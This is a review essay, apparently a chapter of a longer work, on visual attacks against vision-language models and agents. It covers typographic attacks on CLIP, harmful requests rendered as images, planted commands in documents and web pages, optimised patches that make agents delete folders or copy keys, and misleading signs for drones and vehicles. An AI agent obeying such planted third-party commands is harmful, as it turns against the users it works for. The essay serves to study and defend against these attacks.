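The top half multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom half corrects for their overall size. Lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. To classify a photo, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of an apple", and picks the caption with the highest score.

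CLIP learned to read without being explicitly trained to. A photo of a bakery often has the word "bakery" both above the door and in the caption, so an encoder that picks up the sign can match the photo to its caption more reliably. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. They found that its reading was limited to what its training data had covered. OpenAI had filtered the captions to English, but CLIP also responded to some words in French, German, Spanish and Indonesian. It could recognise Arabic or Chinese script, but the team found no word in a non-Latin script whose meaning it had learned. A label in Chinese characters would presumably have had much less effect on the apple's classification.

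Reading helps a model when the words are true. *Pixels still beat text*, a later test of CLIP, reports that the model correctly classified 87.37% of CIFAR-10 test pictures without any training on that dataset, and 100% when a handwritten label naming the correct class was pasted onto each picture. Written words therefore resemble the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, except that people can see them too.

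### Units that respond to a thing and its name

Goh's team examined units in CLIP's image encoder, each of which computes one of the network's intermediate values. Many responded to the same subject in several forms. One responded to photos of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By contrast, a person-detecting unit in an older network responded to photos of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

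A linear classifier built on these units put the right class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time even when it used only about three units per class, so a single unit can strongly influence the answer. If a unit that counts towards "piggy bank" also responds to dollar signs, writing dollar signs across a photo of a dog raises the score for "piggy bank". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, reports that this fooled the model.

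To measure how often such attacks work, the team overlaid one word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, always in the same places. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's top answer to the intended class.

| Text added | Intended answer | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
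| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The team found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking at which text the relevant units responded to. None of them is the name of its target class, so CLIP wasn't just matching the written letters to a class name. The team used the units to predict attacks that then worked, which is better evidence for this explanation than finding a matching unit after an attack. An arbitrary word would succeed less often than these rates suggest, since these were among the most effective the team found.

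A network that can't read is immune to this attack. Eight words might still confuse it by covering part of the picture, but "trash" wouldn't steer it towards waste containers. The attack is also easy to carry out, because CLIP had already learned to recognise text in different sizes and orientations. An attacker who knows that the model can read needs only pen and paper, whereas Eykholt and colleagues needed a classifier's weights to design their stickers.

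The apple's misclassification was partly due to how the researchers posed the question. ImageNet has classes for Granny Smith apples and iPods but none for an apple with a label on it, so both answers described something in the picture. CLIP erred by giving the label more weight than the fruit. People have a milder form of this weakness, known as the Stroop effect. They are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. On the same test, CLIP had a very high error rate.

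### Do larger models resist false labels better?

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, took 1,162 photos of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note saying "taxi". They also made a copy of each photo with the writing covered in the note's colour, so that only the word differed. Each model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%.

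Across 99 CLIP-like encoders, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and typed words in the same places lowered it by 36. The size of the encoder made no noticeable difference, but the training data did. One encoder design scored between 68% and 92% on the photos with handwriting, depending on its training data. It scored lowest when trained on the extra-large version of the DataComp collection, and 80% when trained on a smaller version.

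Developers can also pass the weakness on through how they select training pictures. When trained on an unfiltered collection called CommonPool, the same design scored 88.7%. When the developers kept only the pictures that an OpenAI CLIP model had matched closely to their captions, the score fell to 71.2%. A model that can read will probably give higher match scores to pictures with the caption's words printed in them, and a new encoder trained on many such pictures is more likely to learn to read.

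Encoders that processed images in finer detail seemed easier to mislead. Among encoders trained on one large collection, the one that divided pictures into patches of 32 by 32 pixels scored 74.7%, while three of the four with 14-pixel patches scored 62% to 63%. Larger sticky notes also did more damage. Both patterns make sense if these encoders fail because they can read the note, but the encoders with smaller patches also differed in size.

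For vision-language models, the results point the other way. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's encoder alone, as used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% |
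| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The three LLaVA models all use the same encoder, which on its own chose the written word about two thirds of the time. The largest LLaVA still named the object correctly in 85% of the photos. Its encoder passed on the misleading word, but the word had less influence on the language model's answer. Size alone does not explain this, because Llama with 90 billion parameters did worse than LLaVA with 34 billion, and the middle-sized LLaVA and Gemma models did no better than the smallest. In a preliminary test, replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted labels better did not clearly improve the results.

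Westerhoff and colleagues also found that larger language models scored higher on tests of reading. A model can therefore be better at both reading and resisting false labels. GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points, so by 2025 a plain false label rarely fooled the strongest of these models when they chose between two answers.

### Reading an instruction and obeying it

Written words can also tell a model what to do. An instruction in a picture works only if the model reads it and then carries it out:

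attack success = chance of reading the words × chance of obeying them once read

Better perception makes a model more likely to read an attacker's written instruction, but how much this helps the attacker depends on how often the model obeys what it reads. If a model reads one in ten instructions written in tiny type and obeys half of those it reads, the attack works 5% of the time, and perfect reading would raise that to 50%. If it obeys only 2% of those it reads, perfect reading would raise the success rate from 0.2% to 2%.

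An experiment in *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) allows a rough test of this formula. The researchers took 1,000 harmful requests, most of them worded to get around a model's refusals, and rendered each as black text on a white 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, varying the font size from 6 to 28 pixels. They gave the images to four models with the prompt "Follow the instructions in the image", and GPT-4o judged whether each model had complied.

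| Model | 6 pixels | 8 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | As ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0% | 67.9% | 73.5% | 73.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 40.8% | 43.1% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

The attack's success rate rose steeply as the text grew from 6 to 10 pixels, then levelled off. Once the models could read the text, making it larger didn't help the attack. Small differences among the larger sizes mean little, because a repeat of the 20-pixel test gave 6.0% for GPT-4o and 43.4% for Qwen.

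At 20 pixels, Mistral complied almost ten times as often as GPT-4o. Differences in reading are unlikely to explain a gap that size, so most of it probably comes from how readily each model refuses. The prompt told the models to follow the image, so "obeying" here meant failing to refuse a harmful request. The models did not have to distinguish their user's words from someone else's. The three commercial models ran with their providers' guardrails (extra filters around the model) switched off, so a customer might have seen lower compliance rates.

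If each model could read all the 20-pixel requests, and type size didn't affect its chance of obeying what it read, then dividing its success rate at 6 pixels by its rate at 20 pixels gives the share of 6-pixel requests it could read. That share is about 4% for GPT-4o, 7% for Claude, 20% for Mistral and 50% for Qwen. Under these assumptions, Qwen, the smallest of the four models, was the best at reading tiny type. These differences may come more from how each service handles images than from the models, since a service that shrinks a picture before passing it to the model would make 6-pixel type harder to read.

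A model's chance of obeying a request can depend on whether the request arrives as text or as an image. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the requests as text but at most 7.7% as images, while Qwen complied about equally often with both. Misreading may account for part of GPT-4o's drop. Some requests included strings of odd characters that a program had optimised to defeat refusals, and a single misread character might stop them from working. GPT-4o's compliance with these requests fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images, although Qwen's didn't fall.

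Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed predicting an attack's success with a separate model that turns the picture and the request into lists of numbers and measures the distance between them. Across the twelve type sizes, smaller distances went with higher success (correlations between −0.71 and −0.93). But the distance generally kept shrinking as the type grew beyond 10 pixels, while success hardly changed. The distance therefore seems to track whether text is legible, and can't show whether a model will obey the text.

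The experiment varied the lettering but not the models' abilities, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of better perception. A model with sharper vision would read smaller text than its predecessor could. This would expose it to instructions the older model couldn't read, such as faint text at the edge of a page, but wouldn't increase the danger from large, clear text that both could read.

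In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) kept the models and requests the same and used small perturbations to make degraded text easier for models to read. Of 50 requests in 6-pixel type, GPT-4o initially couldn't read 35 and refused 10. After the perturbations, it couldn't read 10, refused 28, and complied with only one. Mistral refuses less, and when the perturbations made heavily blurred text more legible, its compliance rose from 52% to 72%. The formula predicts this difference, since extra legibility matters more for a model that tends to obey.

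The follow-up also revealed a weakness in the formula. GPT-4o had refused 10 of the 50 tiny requests before the change, so it must have read at least a fifth of them well enough to object, compared with the 4% that the division implies. A half-legible request may be easier to recognise as harmful than to carry out. In some other tests the perturbations reduced refusals as well as making text legible, and in a few they made Mistral refuse more. Changing a picture can therefore affect both whether a model can read the text and whether it refuses. The 50 requests were also selected because they had worked on GPT-4o and Claude as ordinary text but failed as degraded images.

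### Text that people can read and models miss

Even recent models miss some text that people can read. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 300 pictures that each contained two phrases, one on top of the other. Thin, sharp outlines formed one phrase and soft shading formed the other. Ten people read both phrases completely in 96% of the pictures. The models read between 80% and 99.7% of the outlined phrases but at most 1% of the shaded ones, even when the prompt explained how the two layers fitted together.

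When the researchers shrank the pictures from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, the outlines disappeared and the models read 94% to 100% of the shaded phrases. So the models could recognise the shaded letters, but apparently not while sharper ones lay over them. A website couldn't rely on this for long to show people messages hidden from machines, because a program could shrink the pictures.

If a service resizes a picture before the model receives it, the model may read different words from those an automatic check found in the original. İncidelen and colleagues tested only transcription, in one style of lettering, so their results don't show whether a model would obey an instruction hidden this way.

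### Instructions hidden in documents

In a visual prompt injection, the words come from a third party and the user doesn't want the model to follow them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* with 191 documents, each with a question about its contents. They planted a command in each document, told six models to treat the document as untrusted, and compared how often the models obeyed the command when given the document as text and as page images.

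One kind of command was to add a marker after the answer, another was to give the marker and answer in a set format, and a third was to replace the answer with "You are attacked!". The table shows two of them.

| Model | Add a marker: text → image | Replace the answer: text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
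| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 3.6% → 0% |

Every model obeyed less often when the command was in an image, and poor reading explains only part of this. On a subset of the documents, the team asked three of the models to copy out the planted command instead of answering the question. Gemini read the page images and correctly copied 91% of the commands to add a marker, but it obeyed only 38% when it was answering questions. It copied 96% of the commands to replace the answer and obeyed none. GPT-5-nano copied about half of the marker commands and obeyed none.

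By the formula, Gemini had about a 41% chance of obeying a marker command it had read in an image (38 divided by 91) and a zero chance of obeying a command to replace the answer. A model can therefore be safe against one instruction and vulnerable to another that it reads equally well. Copying is an imperfect test of reading, though. When Qwen was given the replacement commands as text and told to copy them, it instead obeyed them in 89 of 90 cases.

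The team then ran text-recognition software on the page images and gave Qwen the results as text. When the commands were to add a marker or format the answer, Qwen obeyed 41.8% of them in the transcripts, despite recognition errors, but only 1.1% in the images, even though it had copied most of them correctly from the images. For some reason, Qwen was much less likely to follow these commands when they came through its encoder. Better integration of vision and language might remove this difference, which would make the attacks more successful without any improvement in reading, but the study didn't test that.

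Legibility still mattered for commands that Qwen tended to obey. Enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels, or the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels wide, increased how often it obeyed the replacement command by more than 25 percentage points. Attackers who could try several wordings had even more success. When Liu and colleagues put the commands on a separate page and allowed up to eight attempts, Qwen became almost as vulnerable through images as through text. GPT-5-nano remained much less vulnerable through images, even after many attempts.

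### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to tell the model to ignore instructions in the document. Every model in Liu's study was given this warning, but Qwen still obeyed most of the replacement commands. In a smaller test on 48 documents, the user forbade the model to do what the document asked. Qwen added the marker anyway in 91% of cases with text and 53% with images.

Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, moved the instruction to an earlier stage, the image encoder. An ordinary encoder produces the same numbers for a picture whatever the question is, but theirs receives the question along with the picture. They trained it on about 16 million combinations of picture, question and answer. In one example, the encoder ignored a written label when told to attend to the type of fruit, but could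 use the label when told to attend to the text.

This approach doesn't seem to make the encoder worse at reading. On a benchmark of similar-looking pictures, the new encoder answered 66.7% of the items about text correctly, compared with 26.7% for the encoder it was built from. However, one example of the model resisting a label doesn't show how often the defence would work. The defence also relies on a task that makes the text irrelevant. Someone who asks for a summary of a page needs the model to read all of it, including any planted command, and treat that command as information rather than follow it.

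Another option is to find the parts of a network that do the reading and switch them off. Westerhoff and colleagues think defences that alter CLIP's internal workings are promising. But the units that Goh's team described suggest that this could also harm ordinary recognition. For example, switching off a unit that responds both to the word "trash" and to waste containers would make the model worse at recognising waste containers. CLIP also has units that respond mainly to spelling, such as the ending "-ing", which might be safer to remove. Even if the defence removed only the ability to read, though, the model couldn't use a shop sign or a medicine label, or answer questions about documents.

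It is also hard to remove only the dangerous words from an image of text once the encoder has processed it. Liu's team prevented the rest of Qwen's language model from using the positions that held the planted command. This stopped the attack completely when the command was given as text, but when it was in an image, the success rate of the marker command fell only from 53% to 47%, because the encoder had already spread information about the command across the page. Blocking the whole page stopped the attack but also prevented the model from using anything else on it.

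Converting documents to images can serve as a defence, since all six models obeyed planted commands less often when reading images. On the original questions, the models scored between 93% and 102% of their usual level. On questions that required combining two passages, Qwen scored only 62% of its usual level and GPT-5-nano 89%, while the other four lost little or nothing. Coarser images gave Qwen more protection but also lowered its score on ordinary questions, so part of its protection comes from the model reading less well.

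Haiku 5.5 shows that a model can resist planted commands without losing its ability to read. It answered questions about page images slightly better than questions about text, and obeyed none of the commands in the images. Even with text, where legibility isn't a problem, it obeyed at most about 5%. Trying several wordings greatly increased Qwen's failures, but the study didn't test Haiku this way, so Haiku may be less secure against a persistent attacker than these figures suggest.

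## Are more capable agents that see and act easier to hijack?

A model that only answers questions can do little worse than give a bad answer when it reads a planted command in a document, but an agent that reads the same page can also delete a file, send a message or steer a vehicle. Agents spend much of their time looking at things strangers made, such as web pages, emails and street signs, so an attacker may not need access to the agent itself.

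### From a screenshot to a click

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, describe a common design for an agent that operates a computer. It repeats these steps until the task is finished:

1. A program takes a screenshot.
2. A screen parser finds the buttons, text and pictures, draws a numbered box around each one and writes a description of it.
3. A vision-language model receives the marked screenshot, the descriptions, the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a record of earlier steps.
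4. The model writes out its reasoning, its plan and the next action, with the action in a fixed format.
5. Another program picks out the action and carries it out as a click, a keystroke or a command.

Some agents skip the second step and work from the plain screenshot. A robot or drone works similarly, but it uses camera images instead of screenshots and makes movements instead of clicks.

The third step is the weak point because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page together. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to language models' inability to reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted material. If a forum comment tells readers to run a certain command, that command can therefore end up in the agent's plan. An attacker can also achieve this without words, by calculating pixels that make the model write a particular action.

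### Images computed to control a model

In 2023, teams led by Carlini, Qi and Bailey showed that optimised images could control vision-language models. These attacks extended the search that had made AlexNet label images "ostrich", but the goal was to produce whole passages of text instead of a single label. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi's team found one image that could make a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. According to Aichberger and colleagues, Bailey's team used an image to make a model misuse its tools, for example by emailing private data to the attacker.

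An agent is a harder target because the attacker usually controls only part of the screen, and the agent shrinks the screenshot before the model receives it along with thousands of words of other text. Aichberger's team tested whether an attack could still work under these conditions. They had full knowledge of the Llama 3.2 Vision model that ran the agent, and they slightly altered a desktop background and a picture in a social media post, each covering about a seventh of the screen. The changes were meant to make the model write a short program that would exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website.

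Images tuned to one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair but never on a different screenshot. Images tuned on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together also worked on new requests and screenshots. Their success rate was 100% when the model's word choice was least random and 75% to 90% when it was most random.

A single image could also control three versions of Llama, but it failed on a fourth that the team hadn't used to compute the image. Attackers therefore need to know which model an agent uses and have a copy of it. Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents become as popular as chatbots, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. That is true, but the success rate may be zero on models the attacker hasn't prepared for.

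The previous test stopped once the model had written the program. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether the attack then affected the computer. They put computed patches on test web pages and gave harmless tasks to agents built on five open models, with 120 cases for each model. The attacker's goals included copying a private key and deleting a folder.

| Model behind the agent | Wrote the attacker's command | Agent accepted it as an action | Computer changed |
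|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The first column appears to come from stored screenshots and the other two from live pages, so some of the drop between them reflects how a browser displays and crops a picture rather than a failing of the agent. Most of the later losses are execution errors, such as typing into the wrong window or doing steps in the wrong order. UI-TARS wrote the command every time but never managed to carry it out.

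The two Qwen models ran in the same agent program, and the larger one was harder to hijack at every stage. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more capable models are easier to attack, because Liu and colleagues made a separate patch for each model, and the larger model's patch may have been worse.

The patches were also fragile. In a separate check, one patch worked in 11 of 12 attempts at the position it was made for, and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. Neither study tested a leading commercial model, because the calculation requires the model's weights.

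### Commands on web pages

Attackers can hijack an agent with written commands without access to the model's weights. For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built 306 pages that imitated Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each page contained a visible command in a pop-up, a message or an email, such as an order to find a file of bank details and use it to fill in a form. A person would usually notice the command, but the researchers assumed that nobody was watching the agent.

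Two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were tested on the same cases while controlling a whole computer through screenshots. In the table, "succeeded" is a share of all cases, including those the agent did not attempt.

| Site | Sonnet 3.5 tried | Sonnet 3.5 succeeded | Sonnet 3.7 tried | Sonnet 3.7 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6% | 4.4% | 47.8% | 31.7% |
| Booking.com | 17.8% | 12.2% | 59.4% | 36.7% |
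| BBC News | 1.1% | 0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Messenger | 53.9% | 51.3% | 59.0% | 46.2% |
| Email | 46.2% | 44.9% | 38.5% | 37.2% |

Sonnet 3.7 was much easier to hijack than the older Sonnet 3.5 on the first three sites, which used pop-ups, and about as easy on the other two. Better perception doesn't explain the difference. On the Booking.com pages, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the command as an attack in 64.4% of cases, so it must have read the command. Sonnet 3.7 recognised the attack in only 16.7%.

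Cao and colleagues also tested six models in an agent that could use only a web browser. On the sites with pop-ups, all six tried the planted task in at least 94% of cases. But the command was also in the page's code, which a browser agent can read, so these results don't measure vision alone.

How often the agent tried to carry out the planted command depended heavily on what the user had asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in 96.7% of cases when the task was to reply to emails, compared with 16.7% when it was to summarise them. A command to send something looks less out of place when the agent is already writing replies.

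### Signs for drones and vehicles

A robot's camera picks up any writing in front of it. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put written commands on ordinary objects in simulated streets and buildings, then had ten models answer questions, plan tasks and navigate. The commands worked more than 70% of the time on most of the models, but only 16% to 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because Claude 3.5 Haiku is worse than the others at reading text in images.

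Their test of text size partly supports that idea. In the simulated city, they shrank the object from 13% of the picture to 5%. The attack's success rate fell only from 92% to 84% for GPT-4o, but from 72% to zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 98% to 22% for one version of Gemini. Human volunteers still rated the smaller text four out of five for clarity. If the gap arises because some models read small text better than others, sharper vision lets an attacker attack the model from further away.

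Ling's team counted a model as hijacked if its response contained the attacker's chosen word, which would have included a model that quoted the word while refusing to obey. They used the same measure for the 80% to 98% success rates they report for a real ground vehicle, so those figures don't show how often the vehicle would have followed the sign's instruction.

Burbano and colleagues set a stricter test, in which an attack succeeded only if the model chose the wrong action. A drone had to land on a crowded roof instead of an empty one, or follow the wrong car. A self-driving car had to ignore pedestrians or make another wrong move. The attackers adjusted the wording and look of their signs by trial and error. They knew the developer's instructions to the model but didn't have the models' weights. The table shows how often GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, chose the attacker's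 action in pictures not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a drone | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small real vehicle, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |

On every task, GPT-4o made fewer ordinary mistakes than the other model but was easier to mislead. Burbano's team attributes this vulnerability to GPT-4o's better reading, which let it understand the signs even in scenes they hadn't been tuned for. Of all these agent tests, this one comes closest to showing that better perception makes an agent easier to hijack. But it compares only two models, and the team didn't measure how well either could read the signs. GPT-4o may also have been more likely to act on what it read.

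One of GPT-4o's answers suggests that its willingness to follow the sign mattered. With another vehicle directly ahead, it noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but told its vehicle to go because it took a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" to mean that it was safe. It had perceived the danger correctly but gave the sign more weight. A driving agent can't avoid this by ignoring all writing, because it has to follow road signs.

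### When incompetence protects the user

Two tests with planted text had suggested that an agent's ability helps the attacker. In AgentDojo (2024), which uses simulated tools and, as Liao and colleagues point out, no interactive screen, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. In WASP (2025), which planted text on web pages, agents often began the attacker's task but seldom finished it. If they failed only because they lacked the ability, better agents would be more dangerous.

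Liao's team built a test that counts an agent's attempts to follow a planted command separately from its successes. They planted commands only where ordinary users can write, in forum comments, chat messages and shared files, and the agents saw them through screenshots. In the main test, each agent started on the page with the command, so failing to find the page couldn't protect it. There were 864 cases, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. One of the agents, OpenAI's Operator, pauses to ask its user about risky steps. The last column shows successes divided by attempts.

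| Agent | Tried | Succeeded | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 67% |
| Operator, if the user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 65% |
| Operator, if the user stops it when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% | 54% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried the planted task less often than its predecessor but succeeded more often, because it completed more of its attempts. When the same two models ran in a general-purpose agent program without Anthropic's computer-use tools, they succeeded about equally often (41.4% and 39.3%), so the tools around a model can matter as much as the model. No agent managed to steal a file through the forum or the shared storage, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in at least half of those cases.

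Liao and colleagues then chose 50 of the most successful attacks and made agents start from the beginning, so the agents first had to find the page. The team included newer Claude models and sorted the outcomes by hand. Their counts allow each success rate to be split into three factors that multiply to give the total.

| Model | Reached the command | Tried it, once reached | Finished it, once tried | Overall success |
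|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

(Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 60% overall, isn't in the table because its published outcomes add up to 47 instead of 50.)

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, all three parts rose, and the attacker's success rate went from about half to more than four fifths. Much of that increase came from competence, because Opus 4.5 hardly ever got lost or failed to finish. Opus 4.6 was at least as competent, but in 25 of the 50 cases it identified the command as an attack in its reasoning and carried on with the user's task. Its overall rate matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but attacks on the older model failed mostly by accident.

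These percentages overstate the everyday risk, because Liao's team picked attacks that had worked well before. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of the agents for choosing those attacks, which also makes that model look worse. The breakdown can't isolate perception, because an agent that reaches the right page more often may see the screen better, plan better or both.

### Capability in a public competition

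A much larger test didn't clearly show the same pattern as *AgentDojo*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while acting as agents with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Commands hidden in outside data, such as log entries, worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

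The organisers compared how easily each model could be attacked with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in robustness despite having similar abilities, and GPT-4.5 wasn't correspondingly harder to attack than GPT-4o, though it is far larger and more capable. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all, a less encouraging result than Zaremba and colleagues found for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

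This conflicts with the evidence on incompetence less than it seems. A score on science questions is a poor measure of how well an agent can use a desktop. Simulated tools are also probably easier to operate than a real screen, so weak models had fewer chances to fail by accident. The attacks were essentially text, so the competition did not directly test whether better vision makes an agent easier to hijack.

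### Resistance in the model and checks around it

Added checks can lower the risk. Operator asks permission for critical actions and has a separate check for prompt injections. In the 50 tasks that started from the beginning, attacks succeeded 42% of the time when the simulated user approved everything and 10% when the user stopped at each warning. The injection check accounted for 30 of the blocked attacks and the permission requests for 3. The model was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the checks and depended on a person paying attention.

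The effect of Claude's safeguards is harder to separate from that of the model itself. Cao and colleagues say Sonnet 3.7 resisted attacks better in Anthropic's computer-use program than in the browser agent because of Anthropic's training and extra defences. On the imitation Amazon, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time in the computer-use program and 100% in the browser agent. But on Messenger, they succeeded more often in the computer-use program (46.2%) than in the browser agent (16.7%). The two programs were also tested on different cases, so the comparison can't show how much the defences contributed.

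Simpler defences did little. In *VPI-Bench*, adding a warning to the developer's instructions lowered some attack success rates and raised others. Two tools for detecting injections caught at most 30% of Liao's 50 selected attacks.

Developers also test their own agents, but they choose the attacks and decide what counts as a failure. An outside test that uses the same cases for every model is better evidence of a trend. But Liao's team's outside test used a general style of injection, with phrases already common in earlier research, and Opus 4.6 may have learned to recognise that style. An attacker who studied Opus 4.6 first and then wrote new commands for it would have a better chance of hijacking it.

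An attacker can also keep trying. The competition's organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. The models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules under test after one attempt, and most had broken nearly all of them after ten. Even a command that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, and posting it on 100 web pages costs very little.
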